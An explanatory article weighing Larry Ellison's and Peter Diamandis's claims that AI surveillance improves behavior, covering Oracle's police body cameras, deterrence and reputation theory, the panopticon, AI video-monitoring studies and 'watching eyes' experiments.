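# Does AI surveillance make people behave better? The claims of Larry Ellison and Peter Diamandis and the evidence

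## What Ellison and Diamandis said

AI surveillance means recording people with cameras or other sensors and having software rather than a person examine the recordings. Police departments, schools and homeowners already use forms of it. License plate readers record the plates of passing vehicles, with the time and place, in a searchable database. Other systems compare faces with photographs, listen for gunshots or look for weapons at school entrances. Supporters usually argue that this equipment helps police solve crimes and reach emergencies sooner. Some also argue that it improves behavior, because people who know a machine is always watching will think before they misbehave.

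Two American businessmen have made that further claim unusually plainly. Larry Ellison co-founded Oracle, a company that sells database software and rents out computing power. Peter Diamandis founded the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs large prize competitions for inventors. According to the Milken Institute's *Peter Diamandis*, a short biography, he has also started more than 20 companies and co-founded BOLD Capital Partners, a venture fund with $250 million to invest. Ellison made his remark on 12 September 2024, and Diamandis published his essay on 25 June 2026. The press then presented the two together, so some accounts misdate Ellison's remark to June 2026, 21 months after he made it.

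### Ellison at the analyst meeting

Ellison made his remarks at a meeting that Oracle held for financial analysts. On its page for the event, Oracle (2024) lists a 75-minute question-and-answer session with Ellison and gives his title as chairman and chief technology officer. Some reports call him the chief executive, a post that Safra Catz held. Bicheno (2024), in *Oracle Chairman looks forward to a time of total surveillance*, noted that Ellison kept steering the questions back to Oracle's products. Nobody had asked about policing, but near the end, after a long answer on health care, Ellison brought up, unprompted, other things that AI would change.

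The fullest transcript of what followed is in 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here*. Ellison began with schools, where AI cameras would recognize anyone who did not belong on campus and immediately alert someone. He then discussed police body cameras. He said Oracle's version was just two lenses on a vest, connected to the officer's smartphone, and cost $70, compared with perhaps $7,000 for an ordinary one, though he qualified the second figure with "I don't know." Officers could not turn the camera off themselves. They would ask Oracle for privacy if they wanted two minutes for the bathroom or an hour for lunch with friends, but the camera would keep recording. "The truth is, we don't really turn it off," Ellison said. Nobody could open that part of the recording without a court order.

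In this design, the camera never stops recording, and privacy means restricting who may look. Ellison presented this as a way to protect citizens from police misconduct. The idea has some logic as deterrence, in which people refrain from an act because they expect to be caught and punished. An officer who can switch off the camera no longer has that expectation. 404 Media, otherwise scathing, conceded that officers turning off their cameras is a well-documented problem.

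Video would then stream to headquarters, where software would monitor it constantly and alert the chief or the sheriff to trouble. Ellison gave the example of a man whom five Memphis officers had beaten to death. He said that "can't happen" once everyone at headquarters can see it, because "every police officer is going to be supervised at all times." He said the constant watching would keep the police on their best behavior, and then made the remark for which the session is now known: "Citizens will be on their best behavior," since "we're constantly recording and reporting everything that's going on." He called the arrangement "unimpeachable".

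In that remark, Ellison explained how recording would restrain police officers but said little about how it would restrain citizens. An officer's vest camera would record a beating, software would spot it, and a named superior would be told and could step in. He did not say which acts by citizens the software would report, to whom, or what would happen next. An officer is also an on-duty employee whose employer may supervise and dismiss them, unlike a citizen walking down a street. So even if constant recording does restrain the police, showing that it restrains the public would take a separate argument and separate evidence.

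Ellison finished the list with drones. One would follow a fleeing car so that police need not chase it at high speed, and another would find a forest fire and then descend to check whether anyone was near it. According to Bicheno, he concluded that all this would make the world "a better place". He was making a sales pitch and a hopeful forecast, but the version that circulated in June 2026 often presented his remarks as a warning. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison* gave the correct date of September 2024 but called the sentence a "dire warning" about the loss of privacy, from a man "clearly concerned" about it. The article had reached Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers, by 2 June, about three weeks before Diamandis wrote, and the quote's renewed circulation probably explains much of the confusion over the date.

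Ellison does not seem to have repeated or qualified the remark since. Hetzner (2024), in *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state*, asked Oracle for clarification within the week and got no reply. Ma (2025), in *Larry Ellison once predicted ‘citizens will be on their best behavior’*, asked again a year later, when Oracle was about to take a large role in running TikTok in the United States, and got no immediate answer.

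Ellison came closest to returning to the subject in a conversation with Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, in Dubai on 12 February 2025. The World Governments Summit's *Oracle CTO* (2025) reports that he urged governments to bring all their national data, including health records and genomic data, into one database that an AI model can read. He mentioned privacy as a reason to keep each country's data centers on its own soil. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to ‘unify all the national data’*, added that Ellison also expected such a database to expose fraud, and objected that a single database would be a tempting target for hackers. Catching fraud is related to the 2024 idea, but Ellison made no claim in Dubai about how people behave under cameras. His talk at Oracle's conference in October 2026 was about a universal high income, according to Hale (2026)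 in *Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison thinks AI could make us all rich*.

### The camera that Oracle sells

In 2022, Oracle launched a set of police tools similar to what Ellison described. According to Oracle's announcement, they included a camera bar for the roof of a patrol car, with a dedicated license plate reader and video that others could view in real time. The tools also include software for dispatch, police records and jail management. On its sales page, *Public Safety*, Oracle urges agencies to adopt new tools so that crime "can be anticipated and prevented".

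In October 2025, the sheriff's office of Wright County, Minnesota, was putting the body-worn camera into service, which made it clearer how closely the device matches Ellison's description. Oracle (2025) reported in a press release that 70 percent of the county's 176 sworn personnel were already wearing it. According to Police1, a news site for police officers, the camera can start by itself when a dispatcher sends the officer to a call, and it attaches the video to that incident. The site also reported that once recording starts, the video goes straight to Oracle's cloud over the cellular network, without the docking station that other cameras need.

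Although the camera starts recording on dispatch, it also comes close to recording permanently. Police1 also reported that the device captures footage continuously in the background and keeps it in its own memory. Jason Wine, who directs product innovation for Oracle's local government business, said the company can recover up to five days of video if an officer forgets to press record. Wine said this footage is accessed through a "secure portal", whereas Ellison had promised that access would go through a judge.

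The larger difference is in who monitors the video. Ellison described software that would monitor every feed and raise the alarm. Police1 described a live view through which supervisors can follow an incident, which requires a person to watch the screen. Wright County didn't have even that yet. According to Oracle's release, live streaming was planned for after the next phase of the rollout. The AI features Oracle advertised in another release that day were analytics and voice commands, and Police1 gave examples, such as an officer who speaks a plate number aloud to look it up or dictates a report. A year after the speech, then, Oracle was selling the recording half of Ellison's idea. Neither the Wright County release nor the Police1 article mentions the part that was supposed to make a killing impossible, an alert to the chief when an officer turns violent.

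Wright County hadn't yet offered any evidence on conduct either. The sheriff's office expected to save each officer up to two hours of paperwork a week and hoped for fewer disputes with civilians. The rollout was unfinished, so the office had had little chance to measure results.

Ellison was describing, to people who advise investors, a future in which his own company would collect, store and analyze the video and bill for it. That commercial interest doesn't make him wrong. Oracle's stake in AI has grown a great deal since. Ma reported that Oracle had a $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing power over about five years, and the police cameras must be a very small part of the business by comparison.

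### Diamandis on a world where no one can hide

Diamandis came to the subject through satellites. In the week of the essay, he had interviewed Will Marshall, the chief executive of Planet, which photographs the Earth from about 200 of them. *Visibility, Transparency & Trust* (Diamandis, 2026) is mostly an inventory of sensors in six layers. The first is satellites, with some 13,800 active in low orbit, and the second is drones, with more than a million registered in the United States. The third is self-driving cars. A single Waymo robotaxi carries 13 cameras, 4 laser scanners and 6 radars. The fourth is humanoid robots, which are still few, and the fifth is smartphones, with about 7 billion subscriptions and 14 to 20 sensors in the average handset. The sixth is surveillance cameras (over a billion), doorbell cameras and industrial sensors. Diamandis put the total number of connected devices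 at 21 billion, rising to about 40 billion by 2030, and said AI can now read what they produce.

Only some of the sensors in these figures watch people. The 40 billion includes pressure gauges on pipelines, for example. Planet's next satellites will resolve details of 30 centimeters, so a person seen from above will fill only a pixel or two. Their images can show a new data center or a column of tanks, but they can't identify someone misbehaving in the street. The figures support the forecast that large objects and most public places will be recorded somewhere, but they are not direct evidence of how people respond to being recorded.

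Diamandis wrote that people who know they are being watched "behave different, they behave better," and that there is now "hard data proving it." He offered four bodies of evidence, led by a 2012 trial of body-worn cameras in Rialto, California, and its later repetitions. The others are a review of four decades of studies on street cameras, a review of 114 studies on government disclosure and corruption, and Marshall's argument that satellite images make war less likely, with the Russian buildup before the invasion of Ukraine as the example.

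The four pieces of evidence vary widely in strength. The strongest is an experiment, and the weakest is the opinion of a man who sells satellite images, supported by an example in which, as Diamandis granted, the images "didn't stop the invasion." The disclosure studies concern published documents and the citizen's right to see them, not sensors. The camera evidence comes largely from years when a person, if anyone, looked at the footage. Diamandis cited no test of AI as the watcher, or of all six layers operating at once. His claim about a world where "no one can hide" is his own extrapolation from cameras worn by individual police officers.

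Diamandis wrote that the same network of sensors could serve a surveillance state or an accountable democracy, and he worried about a world in which the powerful see everyone and nobody sees them. "Transparency only builds trust when it points both ways," he wrote. He wanted what is called two-way transparency, in which people can watch those who watch them. Ellison's scheme sends recordings up a hierarchy, to the chief, the sheriff or a judge, with Oracle in between, whereas Diamandis hoped for a world in which anyone could look. He did not explain how to get there, beyond advising parents to "fight, hard" for it. He ended with a question he said he was still considering, whether in such a world we become better "because we choose to, or only because we're being watched."

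That question matters more to his thesis than he acknowledged. If people behave well only while they are being watched, their good behavior won't outlast the surveillance or extend to places it doesn't cover.

Diamandis also promoted a company. In his advice for investors, he named Planet, with its stock ticker, as "one way to play" the coming market in data about the physical world. He does not say in the essay whether he or his fund owns the shares, so his praise of Planet probably warrants some caution. The studies he cited can be judged separately.

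### First reactions

The press was hostile to both men and raised many of the same objections against them. The most common is that police often misbehave on camera. Hetzner cited Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis officer whom a bystander filmed for more than nine minutes as he killed George Floyd. Hetzner also cited Danny Torres, a Miami-Dade officer suspended after his colleagues' cameras recorded him using excessive force on the football player Tyreek Hill. Boing Boing's *TED-stage futurist/longevity salesman says mass surveillance will make us behave* cited Chauvin against Diamandis, along with the 1991 beating of Rodney King by Los Angeles officers.

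Such cases disprove Ellison's statement that a killing like the one in Memphis "can't happen". They are weaker evidence against the claim that cameras improve conduct on average, since that can be true despite terrible exceptions. Some are also poor tests of whether cameras deter misconduct. A resident filmed the King beating from a balcony, and the officers had no reason to think that anyone was recording. Hetzner acknowledged that Chauvin may not have known he was being recorded either. Torres is a better example because his colleagues were wearing body cameras.

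Boing Boing's writer argued that people change their behavior because they fear consequences, and that being seen matters only to the extent that consequences follow. On this view, an officer who expects neither dismissal nor a lawsuit will not mind the camera. If that is right, a camera's effect depends on the institution behind it, and the same device could work in one town and fail in another. Ellison's alarm would partly address the objection by getting the recording to a chief, but the chief would still have to act on it.

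404 Media went through Ellison's proposals one at a time and objected especially to the word "unimpeachable". It cited school weapon detectors that had mistaken notebooks for weapons and missed real ones, facial recognition that had misidentified Black men, and police who had rushed to gunshots that were not gunshots. A system that reports everything to the authorities will also send them false alarms. The site's broader argument was that nearly everything Ellison proposed already exists in some form, and crime still exists too. But this doesn't show that the equipment failed, because it could have reduced crime without eliminating it. To find out, we would need to know how much crime there would have been without the equipment.

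The most sympathetic response came from Philip Lukens, who was police chief in Alliance, Nebraska, until 2023. In Police1's *AI in policing*, he agreed with Ellison that AI needs large amounts of data and could relieve officers of paperwork. He was uneasy about the privacy breaks because officers, their unions and the public might not know that the camera keeps recording. Many departments let a citizen ask an officer to turn the camera off, and an officer who agrees while the device keeps recording is misleading that citizen. Lukens also warned that close supervision adds to stress and staff shortages, and noted that some studies find no significant effect of body cameras on the use of force. He also worried about a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activities, such as reading, speaking or protesting, for fear of being watched.

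When Diamandis's essay appeared, Novak (2026) recalled Ellison's remark in Gizmodo's *Xprize Founder Insists All the New Tech That's Surveilling Humans Makes Us "Behave Better"* and credited TechCrunch with connecting the two. Novak also cited Jamie Siminoff of the doorbell-camera company Ring, who had said in October 2025 that AI could bring crime in ordinary neighborhoods close to zero within a year or two. Novak agreed with Diamandis that watching must go both ways, but objected that the technology does nothing to turn cameras on the powerful and that only legislation could. The Next Web's *Xprize founder says global surveillance is a good thing* likewise objected to who controls the technology, since a handful of companies that disclose little about themselves own the sensors. It also asked who decides what counts as good behavior. Diamandis had advised parents to teach their children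 to live so that "being seen costs you nothing", but whether that advice is safe depends on the standards of whoever is watching.

Privacy organizations do not appear to have responded directly to either man. The closest they came was three weeks before the essay, when an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, set out its general position. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, Guariglia (2026) opposed any use of generative AI for mass government surveillance, arguing that it magnifies violations of constitutional rights. This is an objection of principle that would apply even if the surveillance did make people behave better.

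### Questions that evidence can settle

"People behave better when watched" is several claims at once, and a study can support one of them without touching the rest.

The simplest claim is that watching changes conduct at all. To test it, researchers must compare people under observation with similar people who are not. In a randomized trial, they assign people, shifts or places by chance to be watched or not. With enough cases, the groups will be alike in other respects, so the researchers can attribute a later difference to the watching. In an observational study, they compare watched and unwatched people or places that were not assigned by chance. A town may buy cameras in the year when crime peaks, or retrain its officers in the same month, and crime might then have fallen without the cameras. In good observational studies, researchers try to allow for such factors, but they can't be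 sure they have identified them all. Diamandis called the police-camera research one of the best "natural experiments" in social science. That term normally refers to cases where events, not researchers, happen to divide people into comparable groups. The Rialto study was a randomized trial, which is a stronger design.

A result for one group cannot be applied to another without argument, because officers, drivers, shoplifters, office workers and ministers have different things to hide and to lose. Ellison makes this kind of inference when he extends his claim from the police to citizens. What a study shows also depends on what the researchers counted. Complaints against officers may fall because officers are more polite, or because people with a grievance learn that there is a video and decide not to complain.

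A new camera gets attention, but within weeks people may forget it or discover that nobody acts on what it records. In the Hacker News discussion that CharlesW (2026) opened under the title *Larry Ellison*, one commenter argued that the cost of labor used to limit surveillance, because somebody had to watch, search and interpret the footage, and that AI removes this cost. In Wright County, the sheriff would need nearly as many viewers as deputies to follow every deputy's camera through every shift. If deterrence depends on a real chance that someone will notice, software might make it last where an unwatched camera would not. This still needs to be tested, because results from older cameras cannot settle it.

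The remaining question is how much the surveillance costs and what harm it does through false alarms, misuse of the recordings and chilling effects. A test of the claim has to include these costs and harms, because whether people behave "better" depends on everything they do differently under observation. Cameras in a city square might reduce both assaults and the number of people who come to protest, and a researcher who counted only the assaults would report a success.

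## Theories of why being watched changes behavior

A police officer who knows that a vest camera is running may behave better because he fears punishment, cares what people will think of him, or cannot tell whether anyone at headquarters is looking. He may also take the camera as an insult and do the job with less goodwill. Economists and philosophers have a theory for each of these reactions, and the theories differ on which cameras will work, on whom, and for how long.

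### Deterrence

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offense when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. On this view offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offense as

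EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

Here Y is the gain from the offense, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the chance of conviction, and U converts money into satisfaction. If every dollar matters equally to the person, and not offending brings no gain, the formula means that the person offends if b > p × s, where b is the gain and s is the severity of the punishment. With a $1,000 fine and a one-in-ten chance of conviction, the expected cost is $100. Under this rule, the person would steal $150 but not $80.

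Surveillance deters by raising p, the chance of punishment. In the simple rule, doubling that chance has the same effect as doubling the punishment, so any reason to prefer cameras to longer sentences has to come from evidence. Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded in his review *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment. In Florida, penalties rise sharply when an offender turns 18, yet offending barely falls at that birthday. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. But when police doubled their patrols at high-crime spots in a randomized trial, calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent. After the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's whole police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, while fraud, which visible patrols do less to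 deter, changed less.

Nagin argued that the certainty of being caught deters people only if something unpleasant follows, though it need not be harsh. In one experiment, the imminent threat of even a short stay in jail made people pay overdue fines. He also argued that police deter crime mainly as "sentinels", whose presence stops an offense from happening, and found little evidence that they deter by catching offenders afterwards. A camera cannot intervene, and its recording is useful mostly after the event, so the findings about patrols don't automatically apply to cameras. Ellison's alarm would make a camera more like a sentinel if an officer were near enough to respond. Nagin reported that faster responses to emergency calls had not led to more arrests, perhaps because most people call well after the crime. Software that raised the alarm during the crime would remove that delay.

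### Reputation

Fear of punishment cannot explain why donors like to see their names on hospital wings. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, modeled people who do good for three reasons: they value the cause, they may receive a reward, and they care what others will conclude about them. The reputational part of the payoff is

R = x · [γₐ · E(vₐ | a, y) − γᵧ · E(vᵧ | a, y)]

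The first expectation is the observers' estimate of how public-spirited the person is (vₐ), given the deed (a) and the reward on offer (y). The second is their estimate of how much the person cares about money (vᵧ). The two γ terms are the weights the person puts on seeming public-spirited and on not seeming greedy. Everything is multiplied by x, the visibility of the deed, which covers how likely somebody is to see it, how many people hear about it and how long a record survives. A network of cameras with a searchable archive could increase all three.

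The introduction of voting by mail in Switzerland illustrates the motive. Bénabou and Tirole recount that it made voting easier but hid who had voted. Overall turnout did not rise, and it fell in small communes, where neighbors had presumably noticed who came to the polling station.

The theory implies that it matters who is watching, because people want the good opinion of neighbors, colleagues and relatives, and software has no opinion of them. A recording that only a machine examines gives people almost no reputational reason to behave better, unless the machine may pass it on to somebody. Reputation should therefore work better in Diamandis's world, where anyone can look, than in Ellison's, where footage goes to a chief or a judge. But publicity also weakens its own effect, because observers begin to suspect that people who do good on camera are doing it for show. The model also assumes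 that the audience admires public spirit, so an officer whose colleagues admire roughness could behave worse in front of them.

### The panopticon

*Panopticon*, a series of letters that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1787, describes a circular building that his brother had designed. Prisoners, workers or pupils would occupy cells around the edge, and an inspector would sit in a lodge at the center. Blinds and partitions would keep the inmates from seeing whether the lodge was occupied. Bentham wrote that ideally someone would watch each inmate at every instant. Since this was impossible, the next best thing was for each inmate to have reason to believe he was being watched and no way to check.

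Bentham was already trying to save labor. He expected one inspector to control more people than any earlier building had held, and he wanted the inspector's family to live in the lodge. He thought that, with little else to look at, they would watch the prisoners the way townspeople look out of their windows, so the prison would have several inspectors "though only one be paid for it".

In *Discipline & Punish* (1977), the French philosopher Michel Foucault made the building a model of modern power, in which surveillance is "permanent in its effects, even if it is discontinuous in its action". Because the prisoner can never be sure he is unobserved, he starts to enforce the rules on himself, and the authorities hardly need to use force. This complicates Diamandis's closing question about choice, because Foucault's prisoner behaves well even when nobody is in the tower, but has not chosen to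 in any sense Diamandis would welcome.

Bentham was less sure that people would behave well just because they believed they were being watched. He wanted the inspector to watch each person as much of the time as possible. Otherwise, he thought, inmates would try small offenses, then larger ones, and so learn "the difference between a loose inspection and a strict one." His view implies that an unmonitored camera will work at first and then lose its effect, while Foucault's account of self-discipline implies that good conduct should last longer. To tell which is right, a study would have to follow people for months after the cameras go up, not just a few weeks.

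Bentham also planned for the guards to be watched. The head keeper could see his subordinates as easily as he could see the prisoners, and the doors would be open to the public, whom he called "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world". This resembles the two-way transparency that Diamandis wants, although the prisoners still could not see into the lodge.

### Distrust and crowding out

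The economist Bruno Frey gave more reason than the theories so far to expect watching to make conduct worse. Frey (1993), in *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?*, argued that employers and employees often have an unwritten understanding based on trust. An employee who is then monitored more closely takes it as a sign of distrust and makes less effort. Economists call this crowding out, because outside control displaces the person's own wish to do well. Frey expected crowding out to outweigh the disciplining effect of monitoring in personal relationships, but not in impersonal ones. Monitoring would then be more likely to worsen conduct when a chief watches the deputies of a small department than when a chain store watches its customers.

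Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, explained how surveillance can discourage workers even when everyone is rational. An employer knows something that the worker does not, such as how hard the task is or how able the worker seems. The worker therefore draws conclusions from the employer's decision to offer a bonus, offer help or use surveillance. If employers closely watch only the workers they doubt, a worker who is closely watched learns that the boss has doubts and becomes discouraged. Bénabou and Tirole developed the argument mainly for rewards, which psychologists' experiments had already shown to backfire in some settings. They concluded that a reward may do little good while it lasts and do harm after the employer withdraws it.

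Their argument requires that the employer have private information and be more inclined to impose control when that information is unfavorable. Putting a camera on every officer doesn't single anyone out, so it should cause less resentment than putting cameras on a chosen few. The whole force may still conclude that the public or the chief distrusts it. The theory also implies that the damage would appear off camera or after the program ends, so researchers who measure conduct only while the cameras are running can miss it.

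### What AI changes in the chain

Becker cited an official estimate that wages and salaries made up 85 to 90 percent of police costs, and noted that technologies such as fingerprinting and wiretapping make convictions cheaper. AI saves labor in examining recordings, but how much this deters people depends on the other steps between an offense and a punishment.

Nagin pointed out that the certainty of punishment is a product of conditional probabilities, running from arrest through prosecution and conviction to a sanction. For surveillance, the chain starts earlier:

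p = P(recorded) × P(noticed) × P(identified) × P(punished)

Each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. The figures below are invented to show how the multiplication works.

| Situation | Recorded | Noticed | Identified | Punished | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People review few recordings | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0027 |
| AI reviews nearly all of them | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1215 |
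| AI reviews them, but punishment is rare | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.01 | about 0.004 |

In the first case, cameras record nine in ten offenses, but an offender's chance of punishment is about one in 370. Better software alone makes that chance 45 times as high, or about one in eight. With a $1,000 fine, the expected cost of an offense rises from $2.70 to $121.50, enough to deter a $50 theft. In the last case, the AI detects just as many offenses, but the authorities punish only 1 in 100 of the offenders they identify. The expected cost falls to about $4, so the $50 theft is profitable again.

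The last case is plausible. In the first case, the authorities identify 900 offenders per 100,000 offenses and punish 270. Once AI reviews the recordings, they identify 40,500 and would have to punish 12,150 to keep the rate at 30 percent. If the courts could still handle only 270, p would not change. A police force that buys the software without expanding anything else may therefore identify many more suspects but deter very little additional crime.

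Multiplying the figures also leaves some things out. Offenders may wear masks, which lowers the chance of identification, or move out of view. They respond to what they believe the chance is, and that belief may be wrong for a long time. Nagin also noted that people can lose a job or their friends' respect because of an arrest, whatever a court decides later. When they do, the last row understates the deterrent.

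### How well and how cheaply software can watch

Recent work on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, gives some idea of how realistic 0.9 is for "noticed". *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on 950 surveillance videos of crimes, almost 34 hours in all. The researchers took one frame per second and asked each model whether it showed, for instance, fighting. The best-balanced model, Qwen2.5-VL, processed the footage in 85 percent less time than it takes to play, and flagged at least one frame in 67 percent of the videos, including 87 percent of the robberies but only 23 percent of the shootings. On 5,909 hand-labeled frames, it flagged 25 percent of those that showed the crime and 6 percent of those that did not. A less selective model, InstructBLIP, flagged 95 percent of the crime frames but also 82 percent of the others, so a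 human reviewer would still have to watch nearly everything.

The 85 percent figure is relative to playback time and excludes the hours officers would spend checking the flagged frames. The task was also easier than real monitoring, because the researchers asked about the kind of crime they knew the video contained. A system monitoring a street would have to check for all 13 kinds. At the measured speed, running 13 separate questions on 156 minutes of footage would take about 297 minutes, so the software would fall behind without more hardware or a broader question. However, all four models date from early 2025 or before, and stronger ones now exist.

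Other researchers have found the same limits. *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a "normality bias", in which models often miss a crime they are shown or describe it in milder terms. *Cerberus* (2025) reports that one vision-language model took nearly 20 times as long as a lighter method, which made it too slow for live use. *Cerberus* therefore uses a cascade, in which a fast filter discards most frames and the slow model examines the rest. Discarding more frames increases the risk of missing incidents.

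Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. In March 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost of having AI examine the output of 100 million American cameras. Notes on his *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026) list one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens (the units in which models process data) per frame, and ten cents per million tokens. These figures come to about $30 billion a year, or some $315 per camera. Paying a guard $20 an hour to watch ten screens around the clock would cost about $17,500 per camera. Patel expected the price of a given capability to fall tenfold each year, which would reduce the national cost to $300 million within two years. However, a thief can snatch a bag in less than the ten seconds between frames, and examining one frame per second, as Cavasin and colleagues did, would cost ten times as much. The estimate also excludes the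 wages of anyone who responds.

Software can also search recorded video in ways that guards rarely could. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, highlights systems that answer plain-language questions about recordings. An investigator could search months later for something that nobody was looking for at the time. A person on the recording could therefore be noticed for as long as it is kept.

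### Less crime, more rule-following, more conformity

Ellison's phrase "best behavior" could mean three things. People may commit fewer crimes such as assault and robbery. They may follow rules more closely, including rules about jaywalking and parking that protect others only slightly. Or they may conform, changing lawful behavior to suit whoever is watching.

Becker counted every violation as crime, down to traffic offenses, but he did not think a society should try to stop all of them. Enforcement costs money, so he asked how many offenses it should permit. Cheap surveillance changes the answer, because rules that were never worth an officer's time become worth enforcing. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) describes automated systems that, like speed cameras, could enforce any rule and issue the fine at once. Such fines might well be effective, since NSI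 (2025), an American research company, ranks the speed of punishment second only to its likelihood as a deterrent. Nagin is more cautious about speed in general, but he allows that in theory a prompt fine is worse for the offender than a late one. Whether the result is an improvement depends on the rules, some of which legislators may have written without expecting anyone to enforce them strictly.

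Being watched can make people conform even without a penalty. Concern for their reputation can lead them to avoid legal behavior that their audience dislikes. The panopticon can have the same effect if people are unsure what the watcher will hold against them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) warns that AI sharply reduces the labor surveillance requires, which extends the reach of governments that want this conformity.

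Ali and Bénabou (2020), in *Image versus Information*, accepted that visibility makes people contribute more to the common good at little cost, but argued that it can make it harder for a government to see how values are changing. Laws have to keep up with those values, and lawmakers learn about them partly from what people do. Divorce, living together unmarried and same-sex relationships, for example, all went from disgrace to broad acceptance. If fear of stigma makes everyone follow the old norm, the government cannot see that fewer people believe in it, and the law stays the same. In their model, even a benevolent government that could publicize everyone's conduct at no cost should therefore leave people some privacy.

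## Experiments in laboratories and workplaces

If people behave well for the sake of their reputation, a machine that nobody consults should have little effect on them. Some psychologists have claimed almost the opposite, that even a photograph of eyes makes people more honest. Researchers have tested that claim in laboratories and cafés, and others have studied employees whose bosses monitor them electronically. Their results also bear on whether people become better or only act better while someone is watching, a question Diamandis left open at the end of his essay in his newsletter, Metatrends.

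### Pictures of eyes

The best-known experiment took place in a coffee room at the University of Newcastle. Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006), in *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, studied 48 members of the psychology division, who paid for their drinks through an honesty box that nobody checked. For ten weeks, the price notice carried a picture of eyes one week and flowers the next. Each week the researchers divided the money collected by the amount of milk used, their best measure of how much people drank. People paid 2.76 times as much in the weeks with eyes, at 42 pence per liter of milk compared with 15 pence in the weeks with flowers.

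Nobody was watching in either case, so fear of getting caught is an unlikely explanation. Bateson and colleagues thought the eyes made people unconsciously concerned about their reputation. But they had only ten weekly totals to compare and did not know who had paid, so a few people who felt guilty could have produced much of the difference. The sums were also tiny. If a liter of milk is enough for 20 cups of tea, full payment for those cups would have been at least £6, so people apparently didn't pay for most drinks even when the eyes were displayed.

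Other researchers have since tested how pictures of eyes affect many kinds of behavior. Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of separate studies into one estimate, had different results. The first was about generosity. Stefanie Northover, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, described it for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). In most of the experiments, researchers asked people to donate to charity or to play a dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much, if any, to give to another. People who saw eyes did not give significantly more (26 experiments with 2,732 people), nor were they significantly more likely to give anything at all (27 experiments with 19,512 people).

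Northover also pointed out that the researchers who found an effect found it under different conditions. In one study the eyes influenced men but not women, and in another they influenced only people who were not angry. One team found an effect when few people were around, and another when many were. Because the exceptions differ from study to study, some are probably due to chance.

The second meta-analysis, *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019), combined 15 experiments on littering, lying, theft and similar acts, with 2,035 people in total. The researchers reported that eyes reduce the risk of antisocial behavior by 35 percent. They argued that this is compatible with the null result for generosity, because bad conduct damages a reputation more reliably than extra generosity improves it.

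The 35 percent figure, however, comes from an odds ratio of 0.65, so it measures the fall in the odds of littering rather than in the share of people who litter. If 40 of every 100 people would normally litter, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 0.65 gives odds of 0.43, which means that about 30 people in 100 litter, a drop of about a quarter.

The average also combines results that differed by type of behavior. Four of the five littering experiments showed a clear reduction. In a café, for example, 19 percent of people left litter when eyes were on display, compared with 36 percent without them. But none of the four experiments on dishonesty showed a clear effect, and drivers were more likely to leave their engines idling when eyes were on display (80 percent) than when they were not (68 percent).

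Some of the posters also carried words. One, aimed at bicycle thieves, had a police logo and the words "We're Watching You", which added a threat to the picture. When Dear and colleagues included the studies with such posters, one statistical model still gave a 35 percent reduction, but another, which gives more weight to large studies, gave only 12 percent. The second figure is lower mainly because of a large trial of posters against dog fouling by the charity Keep Britain Tidy. Fouling fell by roughly half both where the posters hung and in neighboring areas without them. This could mean that the posters did nothing, or that they also influenced dog owners nearby.

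A broader meta-analysis, *How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), suggests that the effect exists but is small. The researchers collected 216 results from 91 articles on all kinds of conduct. They estimate that if half of people would do the right thing without eye cues, about 56 percent would do so with them.

Nettle, one of the coffee-room researchers, argued in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* (2022) that failures in the laboratory do not count against the original result. People in a laboratory know that a researcher is observing them, and most behave generously even without the pictures, so the pictures can't add much. In the coffee room, nobody knew about the experiment, few people were around and few drinkers paid. Nettle knew of no attempt to repeat the experiment directly, but he cited similar field studies that found an effect, including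 one on donations in a Japanese tavern. His explanation is plausible, though Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between types of experiment.

A later study, *No effect of ‘watching eyes’* (Rotella, Sparks and colleagues, 2021), found that students gave no more money when they saw images of eyes or had to decide in public. The researchers registered their methods and predictions in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a favorable analysis afterwards. They gave 355 Canadian students $10 each to divide in a dictator game. Some students first saw stylized eyes on the computer screen, and some saw a blank background. Others wore numbered lanyards, and at the end the experimenter wrote each number and decision on a board for everyone to see.

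The result for the board matters more for surveillance than the result for the eyes, because other people really would learn what the students in the public group had done. Those students felt more observed, yet they were no more generous. Rotella and colleagues acknowledged that many earlier experiments had found people more cooperative under real observation, so one null result does not overturn the general finding. But this one shows that feeling watched does not always make people more generous, at least when little depends on what the observers think.

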